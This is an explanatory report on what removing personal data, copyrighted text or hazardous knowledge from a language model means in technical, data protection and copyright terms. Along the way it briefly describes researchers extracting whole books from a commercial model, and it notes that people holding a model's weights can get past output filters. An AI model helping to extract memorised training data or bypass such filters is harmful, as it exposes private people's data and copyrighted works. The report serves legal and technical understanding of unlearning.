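# What counts as removing personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a language model

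## What it means to remove something from a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web, which include private people's details, copyrighted works and technical material that could help someone do serious harm. Machine unlearning is the family of methods for taking such material out of an existing model. The term covers two goals, and a developer can achieve either without the other. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data, as if the developer had never trained the model on it. Suppression makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content, whether or not the information remains in the model.

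### How text turns into weights

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into probabilities for the next fragment of text, called a token. The weights are random before training. The training program then works through the collection, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights a little to make that token more probable. The larger version of *Apertus*, a model from the research initiative Swiss AI, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each weight. Every training step changes a great many weights at once, and the next step changes them again, so no document ends up with weights of its own.

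Removing something from a language model is different from deleting a row from a database. The row has an address, so an administrator can look it up, delete it and confirm that a query for it comes back empty. A trained model offers no clean way to delete one training example, because nobody can tell from the weights which of them encode it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from this contrast. A developer can search the training dataset and delete documents from it, as with a database, but that helps only the next model. Deleting data from a training set has no effect on a model that has already trained on them, as Gray and Smith note in *Technologist Roundtable* (2025), their summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators.

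Language models store some passages from their training text nearly whole, which researchers call memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested this by giving commercial models the opening of a book and checking how far the continuation followed the original. In most cases the output matched at least part of the first chapter, but it often diverged after that. The researchers recovered two entire in-copyright books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025.

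Most of what a useful model learns is generalisation, which draws on many sources at once. In an example from Gray and Smith, one training document mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and another that John's house is in Washington, DC. A model may then output that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, although no document states this. This fact is latent, whereas observable information appears in the dataset itself. A developer can delete a sentence that contains observable information, but no sentence contains the latent fact, and deleting either of its two sources would also remove a harmless fact.

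### Removal, suppression and the retrained model

The exact definition of removal refers to a second model that usually does not exist. The training dataset consists of a forget set, which holds the data to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. Retraining from scratch means training a new model on the retain set alone. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define removal as exact if the models an unlearning method returns follow the same probability distribution as models retrained from scratch. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The order of the documents can vary, for example, so two runs on identical data can end in different weights, and there is no single retrained model to match. Approximate removal requires only that the two distributions lie within a stated distance of each other. Researchers may measure that distance between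 weights or between outputs.

A model can therefore fail to meet the standard by refusing too much. A model retrained without certain data may still give a partly correct answer about them, from other sources or by inference, so a model that refuses every question on the subject behaves differently from the retrained one. The standard also applies to skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorisation and now has to remove them. A model that no longer answers the problems in that collection would pass a simple test. But if the solutions had made the model better at mathematics in general, and a retrained model would lack that improvement, the developer must remove the improvement too.

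Suppression needs no reference model. A developer can train the model further so that it is less likely to give particular answers or refuses to give them. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and add an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or alters an answer before the user sees it. Bogen and colleagues think these methods are closer to alignment, the wider effort to make models behave as their developers intend, than to unlearning. They also point out that a filter must contain information about what it blocks. A filter for pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system can still contain the information even after it has been removed from the model.

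Removal does not guarantee suppression either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures included personal photographs in which the character appears.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal, but common usage is broader. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods for language models by whether they are intended for removal or suppression, and count both as unlearning. The experts at Gray and Smith's roundtable did not agree on where the boundary lies, but agreed that anyone using the term should specify which approach they mean.

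### What retraining costs

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the gold standard, but it is very expensive. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. A developer that retrains a model already knows how to train it and can skip most of the experiments, so the smaller figure is the better guide, although it covers more than one model. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive single run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates carry substantial uncertainty, but under any plausible correction, retraining would still be too expensive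 to be a sensible response to one person's request for removal.

A developer could instead collect requests and honour them together at the next scheduled retraining. The roundtable had doubts about this approach. As a family of models matures, its developer may prefer to update an existing base model rather than train a new one from scratch, and removing large amounts of data may unintentionally weaken the new model in other areas.

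Most practical methods therefore adjust the existing weights, and they use the terms "forget set" and "retain set" more loosely. The forget set is the text used to make the adjustment, which need not be the exact documents behind the unwanted output. The retain set is often a sample of the remaining training data, or a substitute for it. Including it helps preserve the model's performance on everything else, which training only to forget tends to damage.

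### Closed and open-weight models

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users only send prompts and receive answers. The developer can add a filter for all users at any time. Gray and Smith report that in mid-2025 most developers relied on such filters, while retraining and weight adjustment were still mainly research topics. Outsiders have little way to check what the weights behind a filter contain. Someone who asks a closed model for a phone number and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the weights lack the number or a filter blocked it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

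An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without the developer's filters. For Apertus, one such model, Swiss AI plans to publish an output filter that reflects the deletion requests it has received, and strongly advises users to download and apply it every six months. According to the model's page, no such filter is available yet. Once there is one, it will work only for users who choose to install it. To keep something out of reach of uncooperative users, the developer of an open-weight model has to deal with it in the weights before release.

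### From erasure requests to copyright and hazards

The idea of removing data from a trained model is older than language models. In 2001 Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied how to subtract examples from a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, and in 2015 Cao and Yang wrote about making systems forget. Interest grew from about 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased (Article 17). Researchers asked what this meant for a company that had trained a model on thousands of people's records and then had to erase one person's. Destroying the whole model seemed excessive, so they looked for ways to remove that person's influence with less computation than retraining. These models were mostly classifiers that chose from a short, fixed list of outputs, so removing an example might change an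 answer from "cat" to "dog" but wouldn't produce an answer outside the list.

When models began generating text, their output became a source of complaint. In 2023 researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT, and The New York Times sued OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's reproduction of its articles. That year Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books, but later analysis found residual traces, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). In under ten years, the target of removal had grown from one person's record to a field of knowledge. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, from May 2024, presented unlearning as a way to help remove capabilities that could help people make explosives, bioweapons and chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues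 quote the passage with some scepticism.

### Three demands on one model

Imagine a single model, trained on a large part of the public web, whose developer receives three demands in the same week.

Suppose a private person wants her phone number removed from a language model. The number appears on a few pages in the training data, formatted differently on each, so a search for one format misses the others. Even if the developer finds every instance and retrains the model without them, the new weights still encode what phone numbers look like in general. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may generate a specific number even after its developer has removed all the data associated with it.

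When a music publisher wants a model to stop reproducing a song, it is difficult to identify the forget set, the training data that the model should forget. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training collection for the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching stretches in at least 147 documents. Five-word sequences from the collection covered 94 per cent of the lyric, and 25-word sequences covered 56 per cent. The words appear on lyric sites and in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a food review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich. Seven-word matches also covered roughly a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd, which came out after the collection closed, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Jha and colleagues stress that matching words do not prove that a document caused the model's output,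 so a list of matches is only a rough guide to the forget set. They also treat the song's wording and the facts about it as separate targets, so a model that stops reproducing the lyric should still answer questions about what the song contains.

The last demand comes from a safety evaluator, who wants know-how about dangerous pathogens removed from the model. A few documents are hazardous in themselves, but much of the concern is about latent information, which a model can assemble from harmless or useful sources. Bogen and colleagues note that a secondary-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be far too broad. The demand could cover only step-by-step instructions for a weapon, or the science around them too. Yoon and colleagues regard that choice as a policy decision that inspecting the dataset cannot settle.

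### Four questions

Data protection law, copyright law and safety evaluation each have to answer four questions about demands like these, and their answers differ.

The target of removal can be a set of records, a particular wording, or a capability. The type of target determines whether a model retrained without the relevant records can serve as the standard for judging success. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that facts and capabilities may derive from records nobody can identify. A request to remove such a fact or capability needs an explicit description of the target and a different standard for judging success.

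Removing information from a language model could mean removing it from the dataset, the weights or the outputs, and removing it from one can leave the others unchanged. Products built on language models can also store the information elsewhere. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents, any of which can bring back a phone number after it has been removed from the weights.

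Whether something counts as removed depends on who is trying to recover it. An ordinary user types a question, a determined one tries hundreds of rewordings, and a person who holds the weights can retrain the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible results from weakest to strongest. The weakest is suppression that holds under standard conditions against outsiders who can only send prompts. The strongest is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. This would hold even against people with access to the weights, but achieving it in large models remains an open problem. The ranking somewhat overstates the protection that the strongest result offers, because a user can paste the missing information into a prompt and have even a perfectly retrained model reason about it.

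Gray and Smith's experts wanted the test for removal to fit the aim of the removal. A test for copying should look for exact wording and can let summaries pass, but a test for facts about a private person has to catch them in any wording. Such tests measure how often a model produces the material, and never give a plain yes or no. Xu and colleagues want developers to set the passing thresholds before seeing the results, and would treat a claim as unsupported if its test is missing. Retraining from scratch provides a different kind of evidence, a record of what went into the training run, but for most closed models only the developer can inspect it.

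## The data protection standard: when personal data counts as erased

In the European Union, a woman who wants her phone number removed from a language model can rely on Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure. The regulation does not define erasure, and it predates chatbots built on large language models. Lawyers therefore argue mainly about whether the weights of a trained model contain personal data at all. If they do, she has a claim on the model itself; otherwise, her claim covers only the training dataset and the answers that users see.

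### Who can ask, on what grounds and by when

Any living person, whatever their nationality, can ask a controller to erase personal data about them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a language model this is normally the developer, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model may also be a controller.

A person can demand erasure only on one of six grounds: the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, she withdraws the consent the controller relied on, she objects and the controller has no overriding reason to keep using the data, the controller used the data unlawfully, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from her as a child.

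Developers that scrape the web have rarely asked for consent, so people usually have none to withdraw. Developers usually rely instead on legitimate interest, a legal basis for using personal data without consent when the use is necessary for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues in *Large language models and data protection* that this is the only basis that could apply to training, and doubts that indiscriminate scraping can satisfy it. People have a right to object when a developer relies on this basis. If the woman objects, the developer must either show compelling grounds that override her interests or stop using her data and erase them.

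The controller must act without undue delay and tell the person who requested erasure what it has done within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or one of many. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. These deadlines are reasonable for a database, but few developers could retrain a large model within three months of each request.

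Article 17 has exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archives and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. These exceptions make it harder for a politician than for a private citizen to have facts about her conduct erased. There is no exception for erasure that is technically difficult, and cost appears only in the rule on data that the controller has made public. Under that rule, the controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and its cost, to tell other controllers about the request. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do little about their copies beyond passing on the request.

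Erasing personal data does not always require destroying the record. In December 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that an insurer had met a customer's erasure request by making the data anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to data that nobody can link to a person. This suggests that the goal for a language model could be to change it until nobody can realistically get a person's data out of it, even if the data is not fully removed.

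### Whether the weights contain personal data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, how this definition applies to AI models. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

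In the Board's view, some models contain personal data by design, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Training can also leave personal information "absorbed" in other models' parameters in mathematical form, and this still counts as personal data if someone can get it back out. The Board would call a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used in training, there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting their personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

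The Board does not put a number on "insignificant", and the number of attempts matters as much as the rate of success. Suppose a model gives the woman's real phone number in one of every 10,000 answers to a question. An ordinary user will almost certainly never see it. Someone who asks 10,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once, though they would still have to tell the right number from the wrong ones. The factors the Board lists include the uniqueness of the training records, the extra information available to an attacker, the time and money needed to obtain more, and the state of technology. Because technology improves, a model that passes the test on release could fail it later even if its weights do not change.

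The result also depends on who can access the model. The Board accepts that authorities may require less testing of an internal tool for employees than of a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. But it wants every evaluation to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures applied to outputs may have no effect on someone with that access. An output filter can make leaks through queries less likely, but it is unlikely to make a model anonymous by itself.

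The developer must support its claim with evidence. Authorities should examine its documentation and tests. The tests could include trying to make the model repeat training text, or trying to tell whether a given item was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If an authority finds the documentation unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

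Five months before the Board's opinion, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg had reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. On this view, storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR, and nobody can demand erasure from the model. People can still demand erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and their rights apply in full during training.

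The Hamburg argument begins with tokens, the fragments into which a program splits text. The name "Mia Müller" typically becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores relationships between such fragments, for example that "ller" is more likely than "he" (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort") to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The authority regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with the IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has considered in earlier cases. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

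This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, since each number in the file stands for a character and relates to nobody. But the information about a person is in the sequence, and a model that has memorised a text can produce the right sequence, as the extraction of two novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. The Hamburg authority replies that a model is unlike an encrypted file, because no key will restore all the original training data. That is true, but whether the rest of the data can be restored does not matter to a person who wants one phone number erased.

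Its other argument is that extracting personal data from a model takes disproportionate effort. Text that looks like a leak may match the training data by coincidence, and an attacker needs the training data to check, which developers rarely publish in full. Attacks also take expertise, time and money, and German law may forbid an attacker to break through a developer's safeguards. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, that a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB cites the same paragraph of *Breyer* for its own standard of insignificant likelihood, so on this point the two authorities agree about the law but disagree about how hard extraction is.

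The evidence has supported the EDPB's view. The Hamburg paper describes extraction mainly as something that researchers do to specially adapted models, but the two novels came from a commercial model. A user can also receive a real phone number by asking a plain question, without any attack. The woman can check the answer without the training data because she knows her own number. National authorities must also take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, so a developer that relies on the Hamburg thesis elsewhere in Europe takes a considerable legal risk.

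*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify a person in a particular application. The same weights could then contain personal data in a tool for researching people, but not in one that only sorts invoices.

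The choice also affects companies that use other developers' models. If personal data are extractable, such a company has to check before launch whether the developer trained the model lawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says this would take considerable effort. On the Hamburg view, unlawful training does not affect whether someone else may use the model. The EDPB agrees only if the developer made the model anonymous before deployment and can demonstrate this.

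### Personal data for whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced identifying details with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

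The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). It also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may prevent anyone except the controller from identifying the person. The SRB still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the judgment as support for a relative definition of personal data, which depends on who holds the data. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *It's nothing personal*, this should help companies that train models on third-party datasets and cannot identify the people in them.

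The case was not about AI, but its reasoning could apply to weights. A model might contain personal data for its developer, which has the training data and can test the model freely, but not for a customer who can use it only through a filtered service. The developer could not rely on this difference to refuse the woman's request, because it would be judged on its own means of identifying her. Publishing the weights may weaken its position further, because they would then reach the people best equipped to extract data from them. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that data can be indirectly personal for the organisation that passes them on if the recipients can identify people.

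In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the amendment, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, objected that the change went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

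In their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, the member states rejected the new definition and proposed adding rules on pseudonymisation instead. Their position would also allow companies to train AI on personal data without pseudonymising them, on the basis of legitimate interest, while people keep a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The privacy organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament for its *Ranking* (2026), and describes the Commission's plans for AI as a free pass to use personal data without consent. The existing definition applies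 until the institutions agree.

One provision in the Commission's original proposal covers sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or religion, that remain in a training dataset or model despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. White reports that the member states' position also contains safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training, but the final wording is still open.

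### Search results as a precedent

EU law already accepts suppression in search engines. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still produced links to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was itself a controller and had to remove such links from the results for a search on a person's name, unless something like the person's role in public life justified keeping them. The newspaper did not have to take the notices down, and Google could still link to them in results for other searches.

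The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google 100,000 euros for refusing to delist links from all versions of its search engine. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court held that EU law did not require worldwide delisting. Google had to delist links across the EU and, where necessary, take measures that would prevent or at least seriously discourage people there from finding them by searching for the person's name. The Court left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting in particular cases.

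After a successful delisting request, the information still exists and the search engine still holds it, but a search for the person's name no longer leads to it. The Court treated a list of results under someone's name as a separate use of the data from the original publication, because such a list gives anyone a detailed profile of the person. It required Google to end that use, without redefining erasure as hiding. A chatbot that answers a question about a named person also writes a profile, and a filter that stops the answer does roughly what delisting does.

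The comparison works best for a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, since its operator can drop the same link. It works less well for answers the model generates from its weights. A search engine can match a link by its exact address and confirm its removal, but a chatbot can state a fact in many different words and describe someone without using their name, so a filter that matches names will miss some answers.

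The justification for keeping the data also differs. Google could leave the auction notices in its index because they were lawfully published and other searches might legitimately lead to them. It is harder to justify keeping a private phone number scraped from the web. If the weights contain the number and the developer has no ground for keeping it, the delisting cases do not justify leaving it there. Delisting also works only when the operator controls the service, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot delist anything from copies that other people have downloaded.

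### False statements about real people

Chatbots also invent personal details, and then there may be nothing in the training data to delete. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to certain prompts only by also blocking other information about the person.

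In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint with Norway's data protection authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop it producing such results.

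The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The dispute over whether models store personal data matters less here, because the EDPB's opinion expressly covers inaccurate data that a model infers statistically, and the Hamburg authority accepts that people have rights over outputs. But there is no forget set for this kind of error. If a developer deleted every page that mentions Holmen and retrained the model, the new model might still generate a false claim that he committed a crime. It would have even less information about him, so it might generate more false details. Comparison with a retrained model therefore can't show whether the developer has fixed the error.

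The remaining remedies all change the model's answers. After ChatGPT began to search the web for information about people, it stopped calling Holmen a murderer, though noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. A developer can also train a model to answer that it doesn't know who someone is, or block the name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal. Blocking his name kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from making any true statement about Hood or anyone who shares his name.

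In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a search engine must delist a page if the person it concerns provides evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the person does not have to win a case against the publisher first. A similar rule would suit chatbots. Holmen could easily show that he had no conviction, and the story has no publisher to defend it.

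### What authorities accept and what they have ordered

The CNIL's recommendations of February 2025, which are among the most practical guidance for developers, treat rights over a training dataset separately from rights over a model. A developer may refuse a request about the model if it cannot identify the person there, or if compliance would be disproportionate. Where the right applies, the CNIL looks first to retraining, which the developer can do periodically and for many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts other measures, such as robust output filters. It prefers limiting the output of personal data through general rules rather than through a blacklist of people who have complained, which would itself be a new file of personal data.

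In July 2025 the CNIL added guidance on deciding whether the GDPR applies to a model. The CNIL says developers should attack the model to see what personal data they can extract. It accepts that a system built around a non-anonymous model may still fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction through the system sufficiently unlikely. The CNIL therefore gives filters more weight than the EDPB does when it assesses the model alone.

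In joint guidance of May 2024, Germany's data protection authorities took the stricter view that filtering outputs is generally not erasure under Article 17, because the data behind the output may still be in the model in a form that relates to the person. They still recommended filters as a protection. The Hamburg authority, a member of this group, published its own paper taking a contrary view two months later.

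The EDPB discusses unlearning among the extra safeguards that can strengthen a developer's claim to legitimate interest. It suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the result, so that the developer can assess suitable unlearning techniques. The safeguards also include output filters and methods applied after training that are intended to remove or suppress personal data. The Board does not endorse any of these measures as a sufficient answer to an erasure request.

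If a developer has broken the law, authorities may order it to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. Under the EDPB's opinion, such an order must be proportionate. Authorities may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Feasibility can therefore affect which sanction an authority chooses, but it is not an exception to Article 17.

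No European authority has yet issued a lasting decision on how a developer must erase someone's personal data from a language model. In the most prominent case, the Italian authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024 and, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports, ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the order as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so none remained after the annulment.

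In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with the data of Kakao Pay users, which Kakao Pay had passed on without their consent. The model estimated how likely customers were to have insufficient funds, and was not a language model.

### Deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. In California, residents can require a business above a certain size to delete personal information it has collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45 days. Ways to comply include permanently erasing the information or changing it so that it no longer identifies the person. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as security, free speech and meeting legal duties.

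While the Hamburg paper was causing controversy, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) raised the possibility that US and EU rules would diverge. A month later, in September 2024, California enacted an amendment that contradicted the Hamburg paper. Since January 2025, state law has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it, so Californians have less need to argue about tokens.

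The right is still narrower than the European one. It covers only information that the business collected from the person herself, so it could apply to her chatbot conversations if the developer trained on them, but not to a page scraped from someone else's website. The law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The amendment does not set a test for successful deletion from a model. California's separate Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The requests cover data that brokers acquired from other sources, but they affect a model developer only if it is itself a broker.

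The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a more drastic remedy, requiring companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

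Such an order avoids the dispute over extraction. The FTC has to show only that the company built the model with data it should not have used, not that the model leaks anyone's data, and once the model is deleted, nobody has to measure what it retained. But deletion also destroys everything else the model learned. This may be reasonable for a facial recognition model built from one app's photos. It would be much harder to justify for a language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if only some of its trillions of training tokens were unlawful. None of these three orders concerned a language model, and all three were settlements, so they provide little evidence of how far a court would go if a company fought the remedy.

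### What would satisfy the woman's request

Suppose the woman has a valid claim under Article 17, and the developer of a closed model wants to show it has erased her phone number. On the Hamburg reading, the developer must delete the number from any training data it still keeps and stop the chatbot from giving it out. A filter is enough to stop the chatbot. The relevant evidence is how the chatbot responds to a wide range of questions about her, and it doesn't matter whether someone with access to the weights could recover the number.

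On the EDPB's reading, that possibility means the developer would have to make recovery insignificantly likely even for someone who bypasses the filter. The model would not have to match one retrained without her pages. Unlearning could leave a faint statistical trace of those pages and still succeed, as long as nobody could recover her number from it, while retraining could fail if the developer had overlooked a copy. This test covers only her number. To take the whole model outside the GDPR, the developer would have to show that recovery is insignificantly likely for the personal data of everyone in the training data.

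Under the CNIL's approach, a robust filter can be an acceptable response if retraining is disproportionate, even though the number may remain in the weights. In practice, this is probably the most that one person can obtain from the developer of a large closed model today. A filter is a form of suppression, so an accurate reply to her would say that the developer has blocked her number, not erased it from the model.

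If the model had invented the number or falsely accused her of a crime, the developer could measure success only by how often the falsehood appears in answers. No authority has set an acceptable rate. A developer could report that the statement never appeared in answers to several thousand varied prompts, but a different prompt or the next version of the model might still produce it.

For an open-weight model, a removable filter does not meet the EDPB's test. The developer would have to change the weights, publish a new version and hope that people delete the old one. *Forget Me Not* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) proposes using unlearning as one part of a broader set of privacy protections. For open weights, leaving phone numbers out of the training data would help more, since the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

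## The copyright standard: when a model no longer copies a work

Copyright law has no counterpart to the right to erasure. It gives the owner of a work the exclusive right, subject to exceptions, to copy it and offer it to the public, and lets the owner sue anyone who infringes that right. A music publisher that wants a song removed from a language model must therefore show that the developer has made an unlawful copy or still keeps one. The copy could be in the training dataset, in the weights or in one of the model's answers, and each requires a different response from the developer.

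### Three places to look for a copy

A training dataset consists of ordinary files, and a file that contains a song is a copy of it. Developers usually have several copies of each song. Suno, a US company whose model generates music from written requests, took complete recordings from YouTube, converted them, sorted them into training and test sets, and saved backups, according to Munich Regional Court I's (2026) judgment against the company. Removing a song from a dataset means finding and deleting all these files, unless an exception allows the developer to keep them.

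Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work, such as a song. Nobody can find the song by inspecting the weights, so a court that accepts that they can contain a copy infers it from what the model produces. Under that approach, removal succeeds when nobody can get the song's protected expression out of the model, even if the weights still carry traces of training on it.

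An answer that repeats the song is a new copy. Suppression is enough for this kind of copy, because the developer only has to stop such answers from reaching users.

### Expression, ideas and facts

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. In *Feist v Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that copyright did not protect the white pages of a telephone directory, because names and numbers are facts and nobody had arranged them in an original way. A phone number can therefore be personal data without being anyone's copyrighted work. A music publisher can object when a model reproduces the words or melody of "Never Gonna Give You Up", but not when the model says when the song was released or explains that the singer is promising to be faithful.

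US courts decide whether an output takes too much by asking whether it is substantially similar to the work's protected expression, rather than by applying a fixed word count. In *Harper & Row v Nation* (1985), a magazine infringed copyright by quoting about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, which ran to roughly 200,000 words, because it had taken the most important passages. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even eleven words from a newspaper article could be a partial reproduction if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

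Someone who changes a work's wording but keeps its detailed plot and characters may still infringe copyright. In *Nichols v Universal* (1930), Judge Learned Hand explained that one can describe a play in more and more general terms until only an idea is left, which anyone may use. He thought nobody could say exactly where expression ends and idea begins, which makes it hard to write an automatic test for substantial similarity.

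The difficulty is greatest with fiction, because the author invented the "facts" in a novel or television series. In *Castle Rock v Carol Publishing* (1998), a US appeals court held that a book of 643 trivia questions about the comedy series *Seinfeld* infringed its copyright, although most of the questions were about events in the show. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT when he refused to dismiss authors' claims over its outputs. He found that a jury could consider a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. The ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, but it means that a developer who has removed every verbatim passage from a model's answers may still be liable for infringement.

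The publisher of a reference book or a news report has a weaker claim over a summary, because copyright does not protect the facts in it. A test for copying therefore has to fit the work. For a lyric, it can focus on wording, but for a novel it should also cover long retellings that follow the plot closely. In either case, copyright does not require removing from the model the information that the work exists or what it is about.

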